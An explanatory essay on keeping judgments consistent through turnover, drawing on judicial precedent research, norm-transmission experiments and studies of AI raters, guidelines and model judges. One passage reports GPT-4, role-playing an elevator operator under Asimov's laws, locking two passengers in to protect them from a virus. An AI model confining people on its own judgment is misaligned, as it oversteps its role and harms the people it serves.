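*Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Hinkle, 2016) found that full courts reheard only 0.51% of the panel opinions in a large collection of search-and-seizure cases.

Lee notes that under the Sixth Circuit's rules, a direct conflict with the circuit's own precedent is a reason for full-court review. Earlier research that Hinkle cites found that the ideology of the panel's members and the direction of their decision both affect whether the full court reviews a case. *Ten Years of En Banc Decisions* (Paulson, 2025) reports that the party of the presidents who appointed the panel members helps predict full-court review in the Sixth Circuit. Panels therefore have some reason to consider what their colleagues think of a precedent before they criticize it.

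Hinkle tested whether panels follow earlier panels, using 7,299 panel opinions on search and seizure from 1990 to 2010. Many precedents in this field are irrelevant to a given case, so Hinkle used software to compare the wording of each opinion with that of every earlier one from the same circuit, and kept the more similar half as the precedents the panel might have cited. Hinkle then estimated how closely the direction of each precedent matched the views of the panel's middle judge and the views of the full court's middle judge.

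Panels that cited a precedent treated it negatively 6.0% of the time when it was as far as possible from the full court's views, and 2.7% of the time when it was as close as possible. Distance from the panel's own views made a smaller difference, with rates of 4.3% at the farthest and 2.9% at the closest. Neither distance had a detectable effect on positive treatment.

The full court had much less influence on whether panels cited a precedent at all. Across the whole range of the court's views, the chance that a panel would cite a typical precedent rose only from 5.3% to 5.7%. Hinkle thinks this is because other judges can see criticism of a precedent by reading the opinion, but would have to do their own research to notice that the panel had left one out. A precedent's similarity to the case mattered far more than politics. A precedent more similar than 95% of the alternatives had a 5.6%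 chance of being cited, compared with 2.6% for one more similar than 85% of them.

A panel can soften a criticism and still reach the decision it wants, so judges may do this even to avoid a review that happens only once in 200 cases. Changing the result would mean giving up that decision, which could help explain why studies of votes have produced mixed evidence that judges anticipate review. Panels might also respect their colleagues' opinions, or hear different arguments from lawyers who know the court's leanings. Hinkle adjusted for how earlier panels had treated each precedent, but this does not rule out such explanations. The study also covers a single field with an unusually large stock of precedents, where omissions are especially hard to spot.

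If panels do defer to the full court, they defer to its current members. If new appointments moved a liberal court to the right, its liberal precedents would lose some of their protection, and Hinkle points out that even panels dominated by longer-serving liberal judges may start to adjust to the new majority. Full-court review would then make panels more consistent with one another but less consistent with the court's past decisions. A senior policy team that oversees an AI company's review panels could have the same effect when its members change.

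## Why would newcomers follow decisions they did not make?

Full courts rehear so few cases that fear of reversal can hardly be the only reason panels follow precedents they dislike. Judges may also have their own reasons to follow precedent, which economists and legal scholars have tried to identify. Psychologists have studied a simpler possibility, that newcomers pick up a group's norms from its existing members.

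### A bargain between judges who disagree

*Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) treats precedent as a trade. In its model, a randomly chosen judge decides each case, but every judge cares about every result.

Suppose a strict judge holds drivers liable for going faster than 50 miles an hour, and a lenient judge only for going faster than 70. Let these thresholds be 0 and 1. A judge loses nothing when a case is decided the way they want. Otherwise, the loss is the distance between the case and the judge's threshold, so a judge loses more from a wrong decision when the right answer seems obvious to them. A case is equally likely to be at 1/4 (55 miles an hour) or 3/4 (65), and each judge is equally likely to hear either.

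If both judges follow their own views, the strict one holds both drivers liable and the lenient one excuses both. Under a shared rule at 1/2 (60 miles an hour), both judges excuse the slower driver and hold the faster one liable.

| Case | Judge who decides | Strict judge's loss, own views | Lenient judge's loss, own views | Strict judge's loss, shared rule | Lenient judge's loss, shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
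| 1/4 | Strict | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | Lenient | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Strict | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | Lenient | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The shared rule halves each judge's expected loss. Each judge still gets their preferred result half the time, but now loses only the case they care less about.

The gain disappears if every wrong decision is equally bad. With a loss of 1 for any wrong result, each judge's expected loss is 1/2 with or without the shared rule. A rater who considers a dangerous dose a more serious mistake than an unnecessary referral to a pharmacist can benefit from trading one kind of mistake for the other, but this trade doesn't help a rater who only wants fewer wrong verdicts.

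### Why the bargain needs a future

Judges cannot make a binding agreement to follow the shared rule. When the strict judge hears the case at 1/4, that judge avoids a loss of 1/4 by ignoring the rule, and the lenient judge cannot undo the decision. If there were no more cases, each judge would do better by ignoring the rule. Cameron and colleagues show that cooperation can last if the judges expect more cases and ignoring the rule once would end cooperation permanently.

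Whether this threat works depends on how much a judge cares about the next case compared with the present one. Call this weight δ. If δ is 0.9, the next case counts 90% as much as this one, the case after that 81%, and so on. All future cases together then count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one. In the two-case example, a judge who defects gains 1/4 now but loses an average of 1/8 on every later case. Following the rule is worthwhile if

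(1/8) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/4

which requires δ to be at least 2/3.

The example may make cooperation look easier than it is, because neither case is close to the shared threshold. In the setting for one of Cameron and colleagues' diagrams, cases can fall anywhere on the scale, and the judges agree on a quarter of them. The strict judge must sometimes excuse a driver going just under 60, a loss of almost 1/2, and the required δ rises to about 0.84.

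Judges who care too little about the future for a full agreement may still manage a partial one, which Cameron and colleagues call partial stare decisis. Suppose both judges excuse drivers below 55 and hold drivers above 65 liable, but follow their own views in between. Each concedes only cases near their own threshold, where the loss from a wrong decision is at most 1/4, and in return avoids the wrong decisions with the largest losses. In the same setting, this arrangement provides three quarters of the benefit of a full agreement and requires a δ of only about 0.78.

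American law on police searches may work this way. According to Cameron and colleagues, judges with different outlooks agree about the most intrusive searches of homes and about drugs left in plain view in a car, but their decisions in cases between these extremes look chaotic. A review panel could likewise be inconsistent about borderline painkiller questions and still follow a common rule on all the others.

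The model also predicts more consistency on a more polarized bench, meaning one whose two sides disagree on a larger share of cases. More disagreement makes a breakdown of cooperation more harmful, while the temptation to defect in any one case stays the same. With the figures in Cameron and colleagues' diagrams, raising the share of disputed cases from one third to three quarters lowers the required δ from about 0.92 to 0.84.

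Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, reach a different conclusion because they assume that changing the law takes effort. Only judges who strongly dislike a precedent will therefore try to distinguish it. A polarized bench has more such judges, so the law changes more often. Benjamin and colleagues found that party increasingly influences which opinions judges follow, which seems to fit this account better, although it does not directly test either model.

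Cooperation also depends on the share of cases each judge hears. If the strict judge hears three quarters of them, that judge's expected loss without cooperation falls to 1/8, the same as under the shared rule, so the strict judge no longer has a reason to cooperate. A compromise can then survive only if it moves toward the strict judge's view. Turnover can therefore upset a settled norm by changing the balance between two sides, even if nobody brings a new opinion.

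### How long must a rater expect to stay?

The same arithmetic can illustrate a rater's situation, although Cameron and colleagues did not apply it to rating. Suppose the scale now measures the risk in a painkiller question, and a cautious and a permissive rater disagree about when to refer the user to a pharmacist. Each cares about the project's verdicts only while working there, so the next case matters to a rater only if that rater is still there. If each rater also discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per case, δ is 0.95 times the probability of staying for the next case. For δ to reach 2/3, this probability must be at least 70%.

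This condition applies from one *disputed* case to the next. Raters who judge dozens of items a day will easily meet it from one item to the next, but disputed cases may be much further apart. Suppose one in six of the remaining raters leaves each week, so the average stay is six weeks. If a disputed painkiller question comes up every week, a rater has an 83% chance of staying for the next one, and the bargain can hold. If one comes up every two weeks, the chance is 69%, which is slightly too low. If the required δ is 0.84, the rater needs an 89% chance, so even a weekly question is not enough.

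A known end date is even worse. If everyone knows the project ends on Friday, nobody has a reason to compromise on the last case. Compromising on the second-to-last case then cannot secure cooperation on the last, so nobody has a reason to do that either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first case.

Short contracts therefore weaken this motive for following earlier decisions. The model also assumes judges can see how others decided, but most raters work alone and cannot tell whether their colleagues follow a common rule. The bargain is more plausible on a small standing review panel, especially if its members care how the AI model behaves after they leave.

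### Other reasons to follow precedent

In *Social Constraint or Implicit Collusion?*, published under the name Erin O'Hara, O'Connor (1993) made an earlier and less formal argument for cooperation. Judges who want the law to reflect their own values do better by agreeing to follow each other's precedents than by engaging in "nonproductive competition". As Cameron and colleagues recount, O'Connor also considered judges who divide the law between them, each making the rules in one field and following the other's rules elsewhere. A review panel could let a pharmacist set its norms on doses and a lawyer set its norms on legal advice, but that arrangement might not last if either specialist left.

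*Judicial Legitimacy as a Repeated Game* (Rasmusen, 1994) offers a motive for following precedent that does not require a long career. Each judge in the model serves once, deciding one new question and several old ones. Judges dislike following other people's precedents but want later judges to follow theirs. In a numerical example with 20 old precedents, obeying each one lowers a judge's utility by 100, while each later judge's obedience adds 200, discounted at 5% for each judge further into the future. Judges would most like a custom of following the latest 14 precedents, because the obedience of a fifteenth successor is worth less than 100 today. But they would still be better off with a custom of following all 20 than with one of following none.

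A custom of following precedent needs a penalty for breaking it. Without one, a judge could ignore earlier rulings and still influence later ones. One solution is for later judges to disregard the rulings of anyone who broke the custom and continue to follow everyone else's.

Training newcomers to obey every precedent can therefore backfire, because people who always obey never impose this penalty. With the same figures and a custom of following 14 precedents, the other judges lose their reason to comply once more than about 29% of judges always obey. Rasmusen adds that this is less of a problem on panels where most members follow precedent for its own sake, because they can outvote the rest.

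Rasmusen's motive could apply to a policy reviewer who signs a reasoned decision and wants it to last. It is less likely to apply to a rater who clicks on the better of two answers, since nobody will know whose judgment it was.

In *Why Stare Decisis?*, Anderlini, Felli and Riboni (2013) argue that precedent can be useful even when all judges have the same views. Their reason is time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to announce in advance is not the best choice when the time comes to apply it. In a patent dispute, for example, the company has already paid for its research, so a court can benefit the public by letting competitors copy the invention. But companies that expect such rulings will invest less in research. A court that protects the patent gives up an immediate benefit, and precedent can make this worthwhile by binding later courts that will face the same temptation.

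A review panel could face a similar problem when a user claims to be a nurse and asks for the maximum dose of a restricted drug. An exception might help this user, but if the panel accepts the claim, anyone could get the same information by repeating it. Newcomers who share their predecessors' aims could still be tempted to make the exception each time, so a precedent against it would help them too.

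In Anderlini and colleagues' model, precedent reduces this temptation but never eliminates it. As precedents cover more cases, extending them further brings less benefit, while leniency in the case at hand remains just as attractive, so courts eventually stop extending them.

Judges may also follow precedent because they want to decide cases the way other judges do. In *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*, Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron assume that judges care about both correctness and consistency but are unsure what their colleagues think. A well-known precedent helps them coordinate, so they give it more weight than they would if they cared only about correctness. A newcomer can have this motive from the first day, without expecting to stay or fearing a penalty. Vendors may create the same motive among raters by rewarding agreement with colleagues, if raters can see earlier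 verdicts.

Coordination can also spread mistakes. In 2007 Richard Posner, a prominent judge, wrote an opinion for the Seventh Circuit holding that tracking a car by GPS was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Most other courts took the same view, and Shadmehr and colleagues think Posner's opinion helped them coordinate on it. The courts later reversed their position.

### Norms that outlast the people who started them

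In Rasmusen's model, the same self-interested judges could all follow precedent or all ignore it, depending on what they expect from one another. Rasmusen suggests that tradition is one source of these expectations. To study how traditions survive, psychologists have created small groups in the laboratory and replaced their members.

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell pioneered this method in 1961 with a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Baum, Richerson and colleagues describe the experiment in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*. Most members of the original group were secretly working with the experimenters and publicly gave exaggerated estimates of the movement. The real participants went along with them. The experimenters then gradually replaced these confederates with new participants, and later replaced those participants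 too. The estimates slowly returned to normal, but some exaggeration remained for several replacements after the last confederate had left, so the confederates' estimates were still influencing people who had never met them.

Later experiments used the same illusion to find out what makes a norm last. Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif reported in 1976 that norms faded faster when they were more arbitrary, meaning further from the estimates people would make on their own. In 1977 Lynne Zucker varied how much authority a norm seemed to have. Participants passed on an exaggerated estimate more faithfully when they believed they were part of an organization, and most faithfully when the person who gave the estimate appeared to hold a formal role in it. The results suggest that a review panel's norms might survive turnover better if newcomers see them as the panel's official position rather than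 one colleague's opinion.

Baum and colleagues studied norms that affected how much money people earned. They had 18 groups of four students repeatedly choose between word puzzles on red and blue cards. A solved red puzzle paid each student 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but then the group had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Puzzles took about a minute to solve, so students earned about 10 cents a minute by choosing red. By choosing blue, they earned about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8.3 with two minutes and 6.3 with three.

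The students could talk freely but had to agree on each choice. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the member who had been there longest. This continued for 10 to 15 such "generations", long enough to replace the original group at least twice. Observers recorded what the experienced members told newcomers, which included accurate explanations, false ones that the researchers called "mythology", and plain instructions about what to choose.

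With a three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a two-minute wait, most groups preferred red, but two later shifted sharply toward blue. With a one-minute wait, the groups had only a weak overall preference for blue, and most groups' choices fluctuated. The groups tended to develop the more profitable habit, which was more stable when the difference in earnings was larger.

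Newcomers in this experiment could have discovered for themselves that red paid better, so it is weaker evidence than Jacobs and Campbell's illusion experiment that newcomers learn norms from their predecessors. In the illusion experiment, newcomers had no independent reason to exaggerate, so the group's influence is the more likely explanation.

Rating may be more like the illusion than the puzzles, because a rater who approves an answer about painkillers almost never learns whether it helped or harmed anyone. If consequences do little to reinforce raters' norms, those norms may depend more on contact between newcomers and experienced raters.

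### Staggered or wholesale replacement

The groups in these experiments changed gradually, so each newcomer could learn from someone with experience. Companies sometimes make much more abrupt changes, as Mercor and xAI did. An entirely new group would have nobody to explain the old norm or show how to apply it.

Suppose the four members of a review panel all rate an answer 9 out of 10 for risk, while newcomers would rate it 4 on their own. The panel replaces one member at a time, always the longest-serving. Each newcomer moves four fifths of the way from 4 to the average score of the three remaining members and then stays there. After four replacements, none of the original members is left, but the panel's average is still about 7.5. After eight, it is about 6.3. If all four original members left at once, without meeting their replacements, the average would fall to 4 immediately.

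Staggered turnover slows the drift in this example but does not stop it, much as the exaggerated estimates faded gradually in the laboratory. Replacing two people at a time would have nearly the same effect, with averages of 7.6 after the first complete turnover and 6.3 after the second. In this calculation, the drift slows because newcomers overlap with experienced members, whether or not they arrive one by one. In practice, two newcomers who agree with each other may be harder to persuade than one. Overlap also lets a company compare old and new members on the same cases.

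These experiments provide only indirect support for staggered turnover, because they did not compare it with replacing a whole group at once. The participants were also strangers with little reason to hold strong opinions about a moving light or the color of a card. People might resist a group's norm more firmly when it concerns medical risk or free speech. Staggered terms did not prevent partisan reversals at the National Labor Relations Board. Overlap is unlikely to preserve a norm if the newcomers were chosen because they oppose it.

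Raters who work alone may not benefit from overlap either. A company could keep half of its old raters and still lose the norm if the new ones never see their work or discuss cases with them. Pairing newcomers with experienced raters for their first weeks would provide that contact, but it would also pass on the experienced raters' mistakes, just as the norm that survived in Jacobs and Campbell's groups was a false estimate.

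## Do written guidelines hold judgments steady?

Experienced raters can pass on a norm only to newcomers they meet, but a written guideline can reach people who join after those raters have all left. A company can train newcomers on the text, test them on it and keep every dated version. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a further reason for having one, which is that published rules constrain change by requiring it to be explicit. A guideline that everyone applied in the same way would therefore prevent drift.

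People do not all apply written guidelines in the same way. InstructGPT's raters had written instructions but agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Suppose a guideline tells raters to favor answers that are helpful and answers that refer users to experts. In the painkiller example, the answer with numbers is more helpful, but the other answer refers the user to an expert. Each rater has to decide which principle matters more, and a replacement may decide differently.

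### How much a set of principles leaves open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They measured it in two public datasets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and one known as PKU. For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer, if either, better satisfied each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In about 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers. In the rest, the principles that favored an answer all favored the same one, or no principle favored either.

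When the principles agree on which answer is better, a rater who follows them has nothing to decide. Yet the human raters chose the other answer in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which seems too harsh, because nobody had asked the raters to apply these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The figures therefore show how often raters disagreed with principles they were not using, and some of that disagreement may come from GPT-4o misapplying the principles. Testing whether a guideline would reduce the disagreement would require giving it to some raters and not others.

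Writing more principles would not necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that extra principles cover more cases but probably also create more conflicts, while narrower principles conflict less but leave more cases uncovered. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who explained that rules always have gaps because rule makers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

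When principles conflict, a rater's choices show which ones that rater ranks higher. Buyl and colleagues calculated these rankings with the same kind of formula that turns comparisons into reward scores. They then calculated the percentage of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, which is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for two random ones.

| Ranking compared with the human raters' general preferences | Anthropic's data | PKU |
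|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the same raters' choices (Llama-3 8B) | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Human raters judging safety alone | – | 32% |

The reward model learned the raters' ranking fairly well. The other three models, which had no special training on these choices, mostly differed more. In Anthropic's data, the human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, while these models tended to put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views first. The last row shows the importance of the question. Asking people which answer was safer, instead of which was better, changed the ranking about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o did. (Most of these figures could be off by several points.)

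The last stage of training also failed to bring the language model's ranking closer to the human one. In Anthropic's data, the two rankings differed on 69% of pairs before Buyl and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model with a reward model, and on 71% afterwards. They measured this by asking the language model to choose between answers, so the answers it writes might reflect the raters' priorities better than its choices do.

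### One rule, several readings

Even a single rule can produce different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When the scenario included a deadly virus outbreak, GPT-4 locked two passengers in the elevator to protect them. It later released them under the same law, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

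To measure how common such disagreement is, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. Five openly available models then judged whether the chatbot's answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, since five independent judges who each depart from the usual verdict only 13% of the time would disagree in about half of cases. But on two rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, not far below the 94% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. One of these rules required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

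Courts limit this kind of disagreement with conventions for reading statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or following the law's purpose. He and colleagues tried 12 conventions on the five most disputed rules, giving all the models the same one each time. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no convention. The size of the improvement varied, and only a few conventions reduced disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit. A company could similarly tell raters whether "refer users to experts" covers every medical question or only the dangerous ones.

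Rewriting the rules removed most of the disagreement. In this test, one model judged each conversation under all 12 conventions, and a second model revised five rules to make the verdicts agree. Entropy, the measure of disagreement, is 0 when all 12 verdicts match, about 0.41 when they split 11 to 1, and 1 when they split evenly. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 under the original rules and from 0.02 to 0.10 under the best revisions.

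The revisions may have achieved this partly by making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while its revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. A cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule but plainly satisfies the revision. Three of the five revisions turned a duty into a prohibition in this way. Much of the original disagreement could therefore have been about whether a rule applied to an unrelated conversation. Removing that confusion is useful, but it doesn't show that judges would agree about a conversation that does concern torture.

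Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that a more consistent rule may not be the one its makers intended. Because the 12 "readers" were one model with different instructions, the test does not measure how much rewriting would help human raters.

### Replacing the raters with a model

A developer could also avoid human turnover by having a model apply the guideline. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its verdicts replace human ones in part of the training. Model verdicts are fairly steady when the same question is repeated. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average test–retest score of 0.943 out of 1 for 16 model judges on one benchmark, and 0.911 on a harder one. But reversing the order of the two answers, which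 should be irrelevant, changed the typical judge's verdict 9% of the time on the first benchmark and 17% on the second.

A steady judge can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. In a large group of people some errors cancel out, but asking one model several times helps little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a model's errors were correlated across repeated votes, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. If one model labels everything, its ranking of principles becomes the norm, and the table above shows how much that ranking can differ from that of the people it replaces.

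Developers also replace model judges as newer versions appear. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three models the same instructions and the same 220 to 300 research proposals to score. The table shows how the scores moved, in standard deviations, and what share of the proposals in the old version's top 30% dropped out of the new version's top 30%.

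| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Two runs of the same version also differ somewhat. Changing the version added 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma's average hardly moved because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. For Qwen and Gemma, giving both versions the same facts about the proposals barely narrowed the gap, which counts against the explanation that the newer versions knew more. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put a third of the proposals on opposite sides of a fixed cutoff.

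Some replacements look safer, such as neighboring releases of MiniMax, which Yang and colleagues found differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. But two judges who are each right on 80% of two-way choices can still disagree on up to 40% of them if they make mistakes on different items. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept one prompt fixed across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and found that newer versions did not consistently judge relevance better. These studies mostly concern quality and correctness, and versions might agree more when applying a precise rule on doses, or less when judging what counts as cruel.

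A developer can keep using the same open model indefinitely, but the provider of a hosted model may change it without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant's response style and quality that affected both developers and ChatGPT users. They also record that OpenAI unintentionally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT's "Extended" setting in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. A developer who uses a hosted model as a judge therefore needs to record the model's exact version and settings.

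### When the guideline itself changes

OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Some edits only clarified the text, but others could reverse a label. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include encouraging them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals when there is a credible risk. If a 15-year-old asked the painkiller question, a rater who preferred the answer with numbers in November could correctly prefer a referral in January. The September 2025 revision had also changed how models should decline requests, to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful, so older labels that favored a flat refusal may be out of date.

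On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which ask models to do what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect human agency, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. The revision also changed some default behaviors and dropped much of the detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

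Most existing labels would probably still be valid after this revision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version, it attributed only a small effect to judging older models by newer policies. But the labels that become outdated are likely to concern the topics OpenAI wanted to change.

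Suppose a company has 300 labels on painkiller questions from teenagers, collected under an old guideline, and 80% favor the answer with numbers. It then collects another 100 under a new guideline, and 20% favor that answer. If it merges the two sets without recording which guideline each label was collected under, 65% of the labels favor numbers, and the reward model learns the old rule. The result is also identical to the verdicts of the March pool, where the two groups of raters actually disagreed. Anyone looking at the merged data could mistake a change of rule for a divided pool, and might recruit different raters to fix it.

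If the company records the guideline version, the date and the rater or model for every label, it can find the labels a revision affects and collect only those again. Publishing old versions, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec, also lets outsiders compare them. But the Spec is not a manual for raters, and OpenAI acknowledges that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Raters' instructions could change on different dates from the Spec without the public knowing.

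Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, while the one it published in January 2026 is a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (Fortune, 2026). An article presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the document as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for input on the new constitution, so their reading of the old constitution may have influenced the one that later models follow.

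Broad standards adapt better to unforeseen cases, but they leave more for each reader to decide. The five models that He and colleagues tested already disagreed over the rules from Anthropic's older constitution, and changing readers could matter more with a text that relies more on judgment. Worked examples can limit this effect. The Model Spec pairs some principles with good and bad answers to difficult requests, and OpenAI compares it to a constitution that also needs explicit rulings on messy cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October revision is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they give readers little help with the hard cases, where disagreement is most likely.

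## Does binding raters to past decisions keep them consistent?

A guideline has room for only a few worked examples, but a company can keep the verdicts raters reach on hard cases every day. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) propose using such an archive the way courts use precedent. The rater decides a new case by comparing it with similar old ones and following those decisions, rather than by interpreting a rule.

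### Deriving a verdict from earlier cases

Software first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one. The rater then marks which of the 15 are precedents for the new case and which differ from it in some critical way. The software takes the most common decision among the precedents as the verdict. If there is a tie, or the rater marks no precedents, the software uses the decision from the closest case.

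Suppose a user asks about a second dose of painkiller after two hours and mentions drinking a glass of wine. The rater looks through 15 earlier painkiller questions and marks five as precedents. Three of those ended in a referral to a pharmacist and two in an answer with numbers, so the verdict is a referral, even if the rater would have preferred the numbers. Caputo cites the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah for the view that the core of precedent is sometimes making judges follow decisions they disagree with.

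The rater still has some freedom, because marking only the two cases with numbers would have produced the opposite verdict. Judges have the same freedom when they distinguish a precedent. But the rater has to make 15 separate comparisons, and a supervisor can check each one. Chen and Zhang point out that when two raters disagree, comparing the precedents they marked can help explain why.

A single decision can bind a whole federal circuit, whereas here the binding force comes from several decisions together. Caputo mentions a closer equivalent from civil law countries, *jurisprudence constante*, in which decisions gain something like binding force only after a long series of similar ones. Requiring a series protects against an unusual first panel. In the earlier example, a March panel had a 28% chance of choosing the referral although its pool leaned the other way. The chance that most of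 five such panels would choose it is about 14%.

### How the method compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang tested the method with 95 people. Thirty-five were users of three Reddit communities, r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, who decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. In r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The other 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They formed two groups, people who had been targets of toxic posts and people who had only seen them.

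Some participants worked from precedents and others from written rules. The rules were the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, a list adapted from the instructions given to earlier raters. A verdict counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the average score from earlier raters with the same experience of toxic posts. The researchers also gave both versions of the task to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the verdicts were with binding precedents than with written rules.

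| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |

After marking the cases, the people who worked from precedents also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had only the rules. The same people, looking at the same 15 cases, came closer to the earlier judgments when the software derived the verdict from their markings than when they chose it themselves. Showing raters a few relevant examples may therefore do little unless the examples constrain the verdict.

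This finding is less secure than the comparison with written rules. The sample was small, so a gain that isn't statistically significant could still be real, and Chen and Zhang report no direct test of binding verdicts against free ones. They also could not repeat the comparison with the language model, because the precedents together were too long for a single prompt.

The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole. Free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules, while binding precedents made little difference. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators tended to be lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as stories that might be invented, so there was less ambiguity for precedents to resolve. That could explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why the same cases helped so much as examples.

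The exception deserves some weight because the samples were small. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, with a target of three people per batch for each method. There were three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. The largest gain for people was on r/Coronavirus, so it comes from ten comments and amounts to about seven additional accurate judgments out of thirty. But the average gain was positive in all five groups, and the language model's gains were mostly larger and less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones might benefit more from written rules.

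Chen and Zhang also calculated what would have happened if the software had retrieved fewer cases. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, but results were unpredictable with only one or three cases. Accuracy leveled off at three or five cases for some groups, while accuracy for r/Games was still improving at ten. A company that doesn't already know the right answers has no easy way to find the best number, so retrieving too many cases is safer than too few.

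### Matching the past and surviving turnover

The experiment measured how well people reproduced earlier judgments, not whether judgments stay consistent through years of turnover. It resembles a complete change of raters in one respect, since the participants were not reusing their own past decisions. Newcomers who could consult an archive mostly came closer to the old norm than newcomers who had only the rules. But the archive stayed the same throughout the experiment. In a working project, the newcomers' verdicts would be added to it and become precedents for the next group.

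Small errors could then build up. Suppose every verdict is a yes or a no, each new pool matches the previous pool's verdicts 90% of the time, and its errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If each pool consults only the previous pool's verdicts, agreement with the original pool falls to 82% after two replacements, 76% after three and 66% after five. Using several precedents for each verdict would cancel out some of these errors. A company could also keep the original decisions in the archive permanently and label the verdicts that raters derived from them, so that these aren't counted as new evidence.

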